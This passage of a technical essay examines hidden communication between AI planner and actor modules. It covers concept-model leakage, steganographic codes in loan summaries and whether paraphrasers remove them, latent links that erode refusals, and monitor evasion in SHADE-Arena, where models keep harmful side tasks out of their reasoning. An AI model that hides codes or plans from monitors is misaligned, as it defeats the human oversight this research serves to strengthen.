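where Y is the decision, V is what the actor can see, m is the number of equally common options, and H is the uncertainty in nats that remains when a simple program predicts the decision from the view. With two options and no clue in the view, H is ln 2 and R is zero. If the program is always 90% sure and right that often, H is 0.325 and R is about 0.53.

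In one set of training examples, the scene partly revealed which bowl the robot would move (R = 0.47), and the steering range was 0.19. When the researchers paired examples that showed the same scene but opposite choices, R fell to zero and the steering range rose to 0.65. They made this change only for the plan vector. The same examples might well teach an actor to rely more on written orders, since it could no longer infer the choice from the scene.

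The researchers list several limits. They ran every test in simulation and had to build most of the ambiguous tasks themselves, because existing benchmarks rarely leave two good options open. In the test with the bowls, none of their four advance predictions about effect sizes came true, and adding the plan channel reduced the grasp rate by 0.274, even with the improved examples.

Another of their results may matter more to someone reading the log. They replaced the hand-designed plan with two numbers that have no agreed meaning, which a network had learned from recorded movements. In closed-loop tests, the learned numbers steered the robot about as well as the hand-designed ones, and the difference of 0.03 could be chance. The unreadable version brought no clear benefit in this task. A designer could keep a plan made of named quantities, record it and draw any positions on the camera image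 for a person to check.

### A labelled channel for what the labels miss

Designers can't always name everything the actor needs. A label set for birds may omit the one feature that separates two species, and a list of laundry orders may have no word for a torn seam. In concept models, such gaps encourage leakage through the labels.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give two reasons why models with hard labels are less accurate than models with soft ones, one of which is an insufficient set of labels. They propose adding an explicit side channel of numbers with no assigned meaning, which carries the missing information while the labels keep their meanings. According to course slides from the University of Cambridge, this closed the accuracy gap on hospital data and bird photographs without impairing people's ability to change an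 answer by correcting a label.

Changing a label by hand is a useful test of whether it still affects what the actor does. Suppose the laundry planner sends the word "shirt" and an extra vector. If a person changes the word to "sock" and the robot still picks up the shirt, the vector was controlling its choice. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) point out that an unrestricted side channel improves performance but brings back leakage, and they propose three ways to reduce it.

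Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, goes further and argues that researchers should stop trying to remove leakage altogether. Where the labels are incomplete, as they usually are, a model without leakage can't be accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let X be the picture, C the correct labels, Y the answer and R the extra information. The first condition, sufficiency, is

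I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C),

which means that the extra information covers everything in the picture that helps with the answer and isn't in the labels. The second, localisation, is

I(Y;Lᵢ|Rᵢ,S₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ).

Here Lᵢ is the part of the model's representation that a person changes when correcting label i, and Rᵢ is the rest. S₋ᵢ is what the model passes on for the other labels, and C₋ᵢ is the other correct labels. So changing Lᵢ should affect the answer as much as the true label does, but it can't if the model has stored a second copy of the label elsewhere.

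A simple addition to training encourages the first condition. The program replaces all of the planner's labels with the correct ones, leaves the extra information in place and penalises errors in the final answer. If correcting the labels leaves R untouched and the actor makes the best possible use of what it gets, the average penalty is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can reduce the penalty only by putting more useful information into R. The formula does not enforce localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and reading a correct label in place is simpler than copying it elsewhere. Independent training is the extreme case in which this penalty outweighs everything else.

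The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species with 22 of the usual 112 labels. A model with 500 extra numbers beside its labels, trained with the added penalty, named the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without a side channel. Its labels were almost as accurate (93.7 against 93.9, where 100 is perfect), and correcting them improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independently trained models with different random starting values. Without the added penalty, the average was 2.0.

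In the same experiment, some leaky models without the penalty, including the one with 500 extra numbers, hardly improved when a person corrected their labels. A designer who adds a side channel therefore also has to train the actor to use the labels.

This case is strong if people want an accurate model that they can correct, but weaker if they want a complete record. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers when its labels are incomplete. But such a model's answers depend only on the labels, so the reader has seen everything the actor was given, and missing information shows up as mistakes. If the actor also receives 500 unlabelled numbers, it may answer correctly for reasons that nobody can read.

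The sufficiency condition can also require a side channel to carry information that the designer wants to block. In the loan task, the financial facts leave about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the decision, and nationality removes all of it. If the labels were the financial facts, a side channel would have to carry the remaining 0.88 bits to count as sufficient. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts and unfamiliar data are legitimate concerns, but regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to address it. A designer who adds a side channel for accuracy would therefore need a separate rule about what it may carry.

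### When nobody can read the message

Huzaifa and colleagues also found that the same three systems complied more with harmful requests when they used latent messages instead of text, a problem their accuracy tests would not have revealed. On a compliance scale from 0 to 100, the average score rose from 4.4 with text to 31.1 with latent messages for the planner and actor, from 3.2 to 31.7 for the chain of three, and from 12.5 to 20.8 for the two experts. The researchers had trained the links only on harmless tasks and had not changed the language models, which had been trained to refuse such requests.

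In the planner-actor system, the actor began its reply with a refusal 82% of the time on its own, 84% with text from the planner and 29% with the link. The researchers suggest that training rewarded the link for getting answers and never for preserving refusals, so it learned to push the actor towards answering. Testing the planner and the actor separately would not have revealed the drop in refusals, and the link produced no written message that a person could check for the cause.

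The comparison doesn't prove that unreadable messages caused the harm. The text systems had no additional training, and a planner rewarded only for its actor's answers might learn to discourage refusals in text too, though a person could at least read those messages. The links were also easy to corrupt. When about a tenth of their training examples were harmful, the average score across the three systems rose from 27.9 to 58.2. Training aimed directly at compliance raised it to 76.9, while average accuracy on MATH500 rose from 67.2% to 71.0%, so a test of mathematical ability would not have revealed the problem. Retraining the links to avoid harmful answers greatly reduced compliance without changing the models.

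To address such risks, Liu proposes a hybrid channel, in which a short readable statement accompanies the latent message. The system would bind the two cryptographically so that nobody could swap or alter the latent message on the way. Liu notes that this isn't enough, because a planner with a valid signature can still send a harmful latent message. The statement also has to match what the latent message makes the actor do, and cryptography can't check that.

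In the robot study, Cercola and colleagues gave the actor a plan vector for one cube and a language command for the other at the same time. The robot went for the vector's cube in all 240 trials, which suggests how large the mismatch could be. If the words had been the readable half of a hybrid channel, the log would have recorded the wrong cube every time the two disagreed. A designer can run the same test on any hybrid by changing the text, keeping the vector fixed and watching which one the actor follows.

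## Whether rewriting can remove what the meaning carries

Designers who allow only text between planner and actor must still decide how far to trust a rewriter to remove hidden codes. Supporters of rewriting assume that a code lies in a message's form or wording, which a rewriter can change without changing the instruction. Critics answer that a code can also lie in the message's content, such as the choice of one shirt over another, which a faithful rewriter has to preserve.

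Information theory makes the disagreement more precise. Let S be the secret, C the content that the rewriter must keep, and M′ the rewritten message. A reader can recover C from a faithful rewrite, so M′ reveals at least as much about the secret as C does. If the rewriter also removes every choice of form, M′ depends on the planner's message only through C, and by the data processing inequality it can't reveal more. A perfect rewriter therefore passes on exactly

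I(S;M′) = I(S;C).

How much a rewriter can remove depends on what counts as content. Suppose a plan lists ten garments to wash one after another. If the order makes no difference, the rewriter can sort them alphabetically and remove up to log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits, of information. If the order might matter, the rewriter has to leave the list alone, and all of that information can reach the actor.

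### Six codes and two rewriters

Anwar and colleagues tested the critics' argument in an appendix to their paper on steganography. They used a version of the loan task in which nationality predicts the decision better than the finances do. They trained a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on prepared examples to hide the applicant's nationality in a summary and, as a separate task, to make the decision from such a summary. They tried six codes: two used layout, two used wording and two used meaning. Before the summaries were rewritten, the actor was right every time with all six.

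An untrained copy of the model then rewrote 1,000 new summaries for each code, under either mild or aggressive instructions. The mild instructions were to keep every detail and standardise the style. The aggressive ones were to disrupt layout, word choice and sentence structure while keeping the meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions after rewriting. Its last column shows the percentage of sampled texts that kept their content after aggressive rewriting, as judged by a model that compared them with the originals.

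| Where the code sits | Correct after mild rewriting | Correct after aggressive rewriting | Content preserved by aggressive rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, first code | 100 | 61 | 88 |
| Layout, second code | 96 | 74 | 88 |
| Wording, first code | 84 | 38 | 76 |
| Wording, second code | 50 | 52 | 84 |
| Meaning, first code | 100 | 95 | 81 |
| Meaning, second code | 100 | 100 | 86 |

The mild rewriter fully removed only one code. The aggressive rewriter was far more effective against codes in layout and wording but had almost no effect on codes in meaning. For the second code in meaning, about 83% of neighbouring word pairs in the rewritten summaries were new, but the actor still decided correctly every time.

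The actor was right 38% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, so the rewriter had partly reversed that signal instead of erasing it. An actor that learned about the reversal could flip its answers and be right 62% of the time.

The aggressive rewriter damaged the content of 16% of the sampled texts, compared with 3% for the mild one. It replaced exact sums with vague ones, and in one case labelled a yearly expense figure as monthly. To see whether such errors affected decisions, the researchers rewrote 2,000 summaries that contained no code and gave them to a model that had learned to decide from ordinary summaries. Its overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%. But its accuracy on applications that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%, because the rewriter had blurred details that counted against the applicant, such as high expenses. Similarly, a laundry robot could ruin a shirt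 if a rewriter changed "30 degrees" to "a moderate temperature".

These figures also suggest that training a planner with the aggressive rewriter in place could move hidden codes from the wording into the content, where the rewriter can't remove them. If the reward were the share of correct decisions, plain summaries would score about 66%. Both wording codes and one of the layout codes scored lower, apparently because the actor had come to rely on the code and neglect the finances. Training would tend to discard those three codes and favour the other three, which include both codes carried by meaning.

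Still, the experiment is compatible with the 2023 capacity test, in which most codes carried fewer than 2 bits per answer after rewriting, because each loan summary hid only one bit. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, hid about four to six bits per text and found that a code in meaning survived an ordinary rewriter better than one in wording. Telling the rewriter which feature to flatten reduced the share of messages that arrived intact by 58 to 72 percentage points. But this requires someone to identify the type of code first, and rewriting originally appealed because it might break codes nobody had discovered.

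Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they planted their codes. Codes that emerge during reinforcement learning may be noisier and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave a lot of room to choose what to say. A mathematical proof leaves less, although the choice of which method to try first could still be a signal.

### When a rewriter serves as a test

The same weakness affects a test for hidden codes that, according to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic used on its model Claude Opus 4.6. In this test, another model rewrites reasoning that a model wrote after reinforcement learning. The testers then train one copy of the earlier base model on the original texts and another on the rewritten ones. If both copies perform equally well, they take this as evidence that the reasoning didn't depend on a hidden code.

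But the copies could also perform equally well because a code survived rewriting and both learned it. If the second copy does worse, the rewriter may have removed a code or lost facts that the copy needed, so neither result alone shows whether the original text contained a code.

Anwar and colleagues propose checking the rewriter by measuring the steganographic gap, which is the actor's gain from a message minus an outsider's. In the loan experiment, aggressive rewriting reduced the gap to 13 points or less for every code hidden in layout or wording. For the two codes hidden in meaning, the gap went from 48 to 42 points and from 28 to 30. The check correctly showed that those two codes had survived, but it required an auditor who already knew to ask about the loan decision.

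### A rewriter that makes the code readable

A rewriter can also translate a code into plain language instead of trying to delete it. This reverses the older advice that a rewriter should be too weak to understand the code. Anwar and colleagues tried it on the coin task, using the model that reasons with four code words as both planner and actor, and a model that reasons in plain words as the outsider. They trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters to rewrite the reasoning. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward for each rewrite was

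−[(e_A − d_A) − (e_O − d_O)] − max(0, b_A − e_A).

The variables d, e and b each equal 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. d is for the answer without any reasoning, e for the answer after the rewritten reasoning, and b for the answer after the original reasoning. The subscripts A and O stand for the actor and the outsider.

Suppose both readers answer wrongly without the reasoning, and the actor answers correctly with the original reasoning. A rewrite that leaves the code in place helps only the actor, so the first part of the reward is −1. A rewrite that destroys the content helps neither reader, so the first part is zero, but the second part is −1 because the actor now answers wrongly. A rewrite avoids a penalty only if both readers can use it.

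Before rewriting, the reasoning raised the actor's accuracy by 51 points and the outsider's by about 4. After rewriting, the gains were 51 and 48 points, and the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. A version trained without the first part of the reward was also instructed to replace code words, but it left the gap at 0.91, so the instructions alone evidently weren't enough.

This result is promising for anyone who wants a readable log, but the code was simple and based on word choice. The rewriter also trained with only one outsider, so it could have learned that model's habits, as planners did with frozen actors in the caption experiments. An auditor could check this by giving the rewritten texts to other models and to people.

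Making a code readable also doesn't keep information from the actor. This was fine on the coin task, because the actor was supposed to know which side the coin had landed on. If the laundry planner's message secretly encoded which room the owner was in, the rewriter would put that into a plain sentence, and the actor would still receive it. A person who read the message in time could see the problem and stop the robot.

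### A cue that anyone can read

The tone cue in the original loan task raises a different problem, because it is easy to understand. When Anwar and colleagues repeated that task, Qwen2.5-7B didn't learn the cue by itself, so they first rewarded it for 1,000 training steps for writing positively about one nationality and negatively about the other, then trained it on the loan task for another 2,000 steps.

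The summary helped both the trained actor and an untrained outsider predict the decision, but the outsider gained about twice as much, so the gap (the actor's gain minus the outsider's) was negative. The researchers also removed the applicant's nationality from the application and asked both to name it. The summary helped neither of them. The actor was right 44% of the time and the outsider 46%.

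Both readers thus learned from the summary what to decide, but not why. Its tone did contain information about nationality, since anyone who knew which group got the gloomy summaries could have inferred it. But neither reader could do this, even though one of them had written the summaries.

Whether such a cue counts as hidden under the gap measure depends on the outsider. One of the meaning-based codes in the appendix resembles the tone cue, yet it had a gap of 28 points. The outsider in that test had trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries and learned to decide from the finances. It was right 72% of the time on summaries with the code and 68% on summaries without one, so it hardly responded to the cue. The untrained outsider in the other experiment did respond to tone. A person checking the log could resemble either outsider, depending on whether they read for facts or for the overall impression.

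On one view, the tone is not a side channel, because a gloomy description is part of what a text ordinarily means. The designer's job would then be to make sure that people notice the tone. Before seeing the actor's decision, reviewers could predict it from the whole message, and a rewriter could state the tone outright, for example as "the planner advises against this loan". The dependence on nationality would be a fault in the planner's judgement, which the designer would have to correct through training or by withholding nationality from the planner. A rewriter that merely neutralised the tone would make the log less informative about the planner's advice.

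The other answer is that the tone is a side channel, however readable it is, because it let nationality affect the decision when the designer didn't want it to. The designer then has to restrict what the message can say, perhaps to a form with fields for income and expenses. To test the restriction, an auditor can switch nationalities, as in the original loan experiment, and see whether the messages change systematically. This test requires no outsider, and it also detects signals that no available reader understands.

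The stricter answer loses more useful information, because a planner's tone can also express honest judgement. If the laundry planner writes that a shirt looks too delicate for the machine, a form with fields only for garment and temperature would leave out the warning. Adding a yes-or-no field for delicate fabric would restore it, but the planner could also use that field as a signal.

The tone cue is better described as leakage than as a hidden code, since it passes on information the summary wasn't meant to carry, but in a form other readers can act on. Ruling out a hidden code is enough for a designer who wants people to be able to predict what the actor will do, but one who wants to keep certain facts from the actor needs to rule out leakage. Even a designer who only wants predictability should repeat the gap test throughout training, because the readable tone in the original loan experiment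 later turned into a private convention.

### Longer plans and codes that models find themselves

A better test would use long plans, let the planner and actor develop their own code, and keep the rewriter in place while they learn. *Despite Instructions* met two of these conditions, and its agents still learned to communicate in all three games with rewriting from the start, though less accurately than without rewriting.

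Long plans matter because supporters and critics of rewriting should expect different results from them. A code in meaning has to change what the plan says, and every change could make the plan worse, so supporters can expect the amount of hidden information to stay small. Critics can reply that long plans contain many choices that don't affect the result, such as the order of ten garments, and that the amount of hidden information should grow with the number of these choices.

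Researchers could give the planner a secret that would help the actor earn more reward, vary the length of the secret and the plan, and count how many bits of the secret reach the actor. They would also have to check that each rewrite kept the facts. If only a bit or two got through however long the plan was, rewriting would be a good defence against schemes that need many hidden bits. If the number grew with the plan, designers would also have to limit the planner's choices, for example with fixed menus or a rule for the order of steps. Researchers could also have people read the log as outsiders, to find out which surviving cues they notice.

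## Whether planners develop hidden codes without being taught

The weaknesses of rewriters matter less if planners seldom develop hidden codes on their own. In many rewriting experiments, researchers taught the model its code. If ordinary training doesn't produce codes, a designer can keep a plain text log and do without most of the barriers.

Some people expect ordinary language to last because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they learn from rewards. Plain English works from the start, whereas a code is useful only once the writer uses it and the reader understands it. They see little reason for a model to abandon English unless training penalises it for writing openly. Critics reply that training on results reinforces whatever works, so if an odd phrase happens to improve a model's answers, the model will use it more often, even without intending to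 hide anything. They expect more capable models with longer training to come across more such phrases.

### The test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2023 study of rewriters, tested a production model for hidden codes in 2025 and described the test in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* He collected 10,000 reasoning texts in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly solved a mathematics problem, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases, as in the later test on Claude Opus 4.6. Finally, he tested both copies on new problems from the MATH benchmark, without a rewriter.

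Roger later estimated that the two copies' accuracy differed by only about 1.4 percentage points on a sample of 1,500. Reasoning improved accuracy by more than 50 points. Models did poorly when Roger trained them to answer without reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering.

Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. Their scores were much lower, but about the same for paraphrases as for originals. Paraphrasing the texts in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent, gave somewhat worse results, especially for small models. He also tried deleting words at random before training. Deleting 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly and deleting 20% reduced it a lot, with similar losses for originals and paraphrases. Anthropic calls this result ambiguous, because a base model may be bad at learning from damaged text.

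The published samples suggest that accuracy is a coarse measure of what paraphrasing changes. In one, the original model reached the right answer to a trigonometry problem, −2, and wrote that it would double-check. The paraphraser turned this into "This is wrong." A model trained on such paraphrases correctly worked out that the sine of 330° is −½, declared that wrong too, and tried something else. If accuracy barely changes when a paraphraser turns doubts into false claims of error, it might also barely change when a paraphraser removes a small code.

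### How much a code could contribute

Roger used the gap to estimate how much encoded reasoning could have contributed. Let g be the gap in accuracy and b the share of any code that the paraphraser destroys. If accuracy falls in proportion to the damage, the code contributes

g/b

points in total. Roger thought that paraphrasing had destroyed at least 20% of any link between form and content, which gives an upper limit of 1.4/0.2 = 7 points. That is small beside the 50 points or more that reasoning contributed. He added that a gap of 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal. The same calculation would then allow 25 points.

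The limit is rough even if his 20% is right. If both copies answered about 80% of 1,500 questions correctly, and the answers were independent, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 1.5 points. The true gap could then be a little over 4 points and the limit about 21. Accuracy also may not fall in proportion to the damage, because a code that repeats its information could lose a fifth of its signals and still work.

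A more basic objection is that the paraphraser might leave the code intact. If it always replaced one style with another, a model could learn to use the new style as its code. To prevent this, Roger told the paraphraser to standardise the texts and let it choose its wording partly at random. Neither step removes codes carried by a text's meaning, like the two that survived aggressive rewriting in the loan experiment. b is close to zero for such codes, so g/b sets no useful limit. Roger accepts that paraphrasing would miss them, and guesses that current models use them as little as they use codes in wording.

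The test can also miss a code that the copies fail to learn. The original model might have needed long reinforcement learning to learn it, and 10,000 examples might be too few to teach it to the copies. Both copies would then solve problems without the code and score the same. Comparing their accuracy with the original model's would help, because a copy that matched it could hardly have missed anything important.

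One further doubt is that the paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comes from the same developer as the tested model and might preserve habits the two share. Roger would be very surprised if it could recognise a code and keep it, but he would like to see other paraphrasers tried. Another doubt is that the texts came from a setting that allowed long reasoning, so the tested model had little need to compress its reasoning. Roger thinks the results mostly rule out the view that even mild limits on length produce a lot of hidden reasoning, and he agrees that tighter limits are worth testing.

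### The test in later system cards

Anthropic has since repeated the procedure on stronger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a version that used 11,000 mathematics texts and a newer paraphraser, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which copied long passages less often. Each of the two copies answered every question from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 16 times, and they were about equally accurate. Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its reasoning on mathematics tasks.

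The test is expensive, so Anthropic took the texts from a version of Opus 4.6 that had not finished training. Anthropic expects that any code would emerge gradually, and most of the reinforcement learning was already done. But the private convention in the loan task developed late in training, so a test of the finished model would be more convincing.

Anthropic found the same for Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 texts and an internal mathematics benchmark. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that system card, reports about 86.4% for both copies. Anthropic warns that the likely absence of a code doesn't mean the model writes down everything a monitor would want to know.

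A model can hide a plan without a code by leaving it out of its reasoning text, and paraphrasing that text can't reveal the omission. In a test called SHADE-Arena, testers tell a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning only 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. With a stronger monitor, Mythos Preview completed the side task unnoticed in roughly 4% to 5% of attempts, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's advantage when the models could reason at length to keeping the side task out of its reasoning text.

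The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists several tests of how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning, but no separate section on encoded content. The card describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Jargon isn't a hidden code if an equally able outsider can read it, but a change in wording is a good reason to repeat the paraphrase test, which checks whether wording matters. Anthropic also ranks the later Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

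### Signs of pressure

The optimistic view depends on training not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, a condition developers have found hard to meet. Anthropic tries to keep its rewards from depending on the reasoning text, but it disclosed in the Opus 4.6 card that a technical error had let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a larger error that came to light later exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's reasoning texts to the reward and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

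A reward program can receive the reasoning and still give it little weight, so exposure doesn't always amount to a penalty. The paraphrase tests on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also found no sign of a code in mathematics. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about other subjects. The smaller error in Opus 4.6, for example, involved simulated users who asked for long reports on topics related to misuse.

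Training pressure on one model can also affect later models. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 acknowledges that some of the early models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. So a developer who removes a penalty may still train on text that the penalty shaped.

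The best-known evidence that a penalty changes the reasoning is OpenAI's 2025 finding that models trained against a monitor can learn to hide their misbehaviour from it. Liu and colleagues point out that without such training, a monitor that reads the reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only the model's actions. Penalties on the output alone can have a similar effect on the reasoning through feedback spillover.

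OpenAI's models also show changes whose cause is less clear. Researchers who read o3's reasoning in 2025 found familiar words in places where their usual meaning made little sense. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Neither observation shows that the models use a hidden code. Odd words can be useless leftovers from training, and reasoning can become harder to monitor because it is shorter, denser or incomplete. To show that o3's odd words carried information, someone would have to replace them and find that its answers got worse.

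The loan task is stronger evidence that codes can develop without a penalty, because its planner developed the tone code even in the run that accidentally rewarded open mentions of nationality. However, the researchers designed the task so that one forbidden fact was very valuable, which is unusual in practice.

### Three faults that look alike

Much of this evidence concerns reasoning that is misleading or missing, which people easily confuse with reasoning in code. Liu and colleagues distinguish three faults, which they call pathologies:

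- In post-hoc rationalisation, the model settles on its answer first and then writes plausible reasons for it. Training can encourage this because it usually rewards the right answer, whether or not the answer depended on the reasoning.
- In encoded reasoning, the answer does depend on the text, but through a convention that goes beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers think that training pressure on the reasoning itself may cause this.
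- In internalised reasoning, the model works out the answer in its activations while it writes something uninformative. It needs the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but the content of those tokens makes no difference.

To tell the faults apart, the researchers remove the reasoning, paraphrase it or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated problem, and check whether the model still gives its original answer. The table shows how they expect each change to affect the probability of that answer.

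| Kind of reasoning | Text removed | Text paraphrased | Unrelated text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Falls | Hardly changes | Falls |
| Encoded | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Internalised | Falls | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Post-hoc | Hardly changes | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

They score each change on the same kind of scale as their paraphrase test. If p is the probability of the answer with the original reasoning and p₀ the probability without any, the score for necessity is

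(ln p − ln p₀) / −(ln p + ln p₀).

A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 scores about 0.91, which means that the model needed its reasoning. A score near zero suggests post-hoc rationalisation.

The researchers checked the tests on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, which they trained to show one fault at a time. The three tasks involved strings of bits, calendar dates and shapes in a grid. A comparable model solved fewer than 20% of the problems without reasoning and more than 90% with it. Each test detected the fault it was designed for, but the paraphrase signal faded later in training on the grid task, so a developer who tested only the finished model might miss a code. The researchers also struggled to train encoded or internalised reasoning without losing accuracy, which gives some support to the view that plain language is the easier solution, at least for small models that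 learn from examples.

The tests are imperfect because removing or replacing the reasoning can disrupt even a model that has no fault. The researchers also had to assume that the model had no fault before they trained it.

By these definitions, a model that keeps a side task out of its reasoning text doesn't show encoded reasoning. Any reasoning about that task happens in its activations. Anthropic argues that this limits how sophisticated the reasoning can be, because each step of a long argument has to build on text the model has already written. Opus 4.6 benefits a little from meaningless filler such as a repeated "1 2 3", but the extra computation has to happen almost entirely in parallel. Anthropic therefore doesn't trust reasoning text to be a complete account, but thinks a model rarely does sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a topic that its text doesn't legibly discuss.

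### From one model to two modules

Post-hoc and internalised reasoning are less serious problems in a planner's log, because a made-up reason for washing a shirt doesn't make the instruction itself inaccurate. Meaningless filler may give an isolated actor more time to compute, but it can't convey which shirt to wash, because the actor doesn't receive the planner's activations. The necessity test still applies, but to the planner's messages. If removing them hardly changes what the actor does, the actor is working from its own view of the task, and the log doesn't explain its behaviour.

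Evidence about hidden codes in a single model is harder to apply to a separate planner and actor. A model that rereads its own reasoning uses the same parameters to write and to read, so the writer and reader share any habit. A planner and an actor with different parameters have to develop a shared convention through training. Freezing the actor makes this harder, though the planner can still learn the actor's quirks. If the two are copies of one model, they share habits from the start and are much closer to the single-model case.

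A single model also has an easy alternative to a code. It can leave a fact out of its reasoning and still use it, because the question remains in its context and its cache preserves earlier calculations. An isolated actor has neither the question nor the cache, so the planner must put what the actor needs into the text, openly or in code. Isolation therefore blocks this way of hiding information but makes codes more useful, an effect that tests on single models can't measure.

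The paraphrase tests may also miss codes that carry little information. They look for codes that help a model solve mathematics problems, which probably takes many hidden steps. A laundry planner needs only a few bits to signal which room the owner is in, and such a signal wouldn't affect a model's score on MATH. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel found that models learn to pass hidden messages far more easily than to reason in hidden form, so results about hidden reasoning may make planners look safer than they are.

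Anthropic extends its result to communication between models. It considers Opus 4.6 unlikely to be able to send complex plans to copies of itself in codes that carry a lot of information, and thinks this probably also applies when the copies share a session through memory, compressed context or subagents. Anthropic admits it has no direct evidence about codes in the model's ordinary output. The argument also doesn't cover short signals, or pairs of models trained together on the same reward.

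The loan task and the communication games are therefore better evidence than the system cards about a planner and actor that learn together. The cards are more relevant when a designer uses a general language model as the planner and connects it to a frozen actor it has never trained with. In that case, they give reason to doubt that the planner is passing long hidden plans to the actor, as long as nobody then trains the planner on the actor's results.
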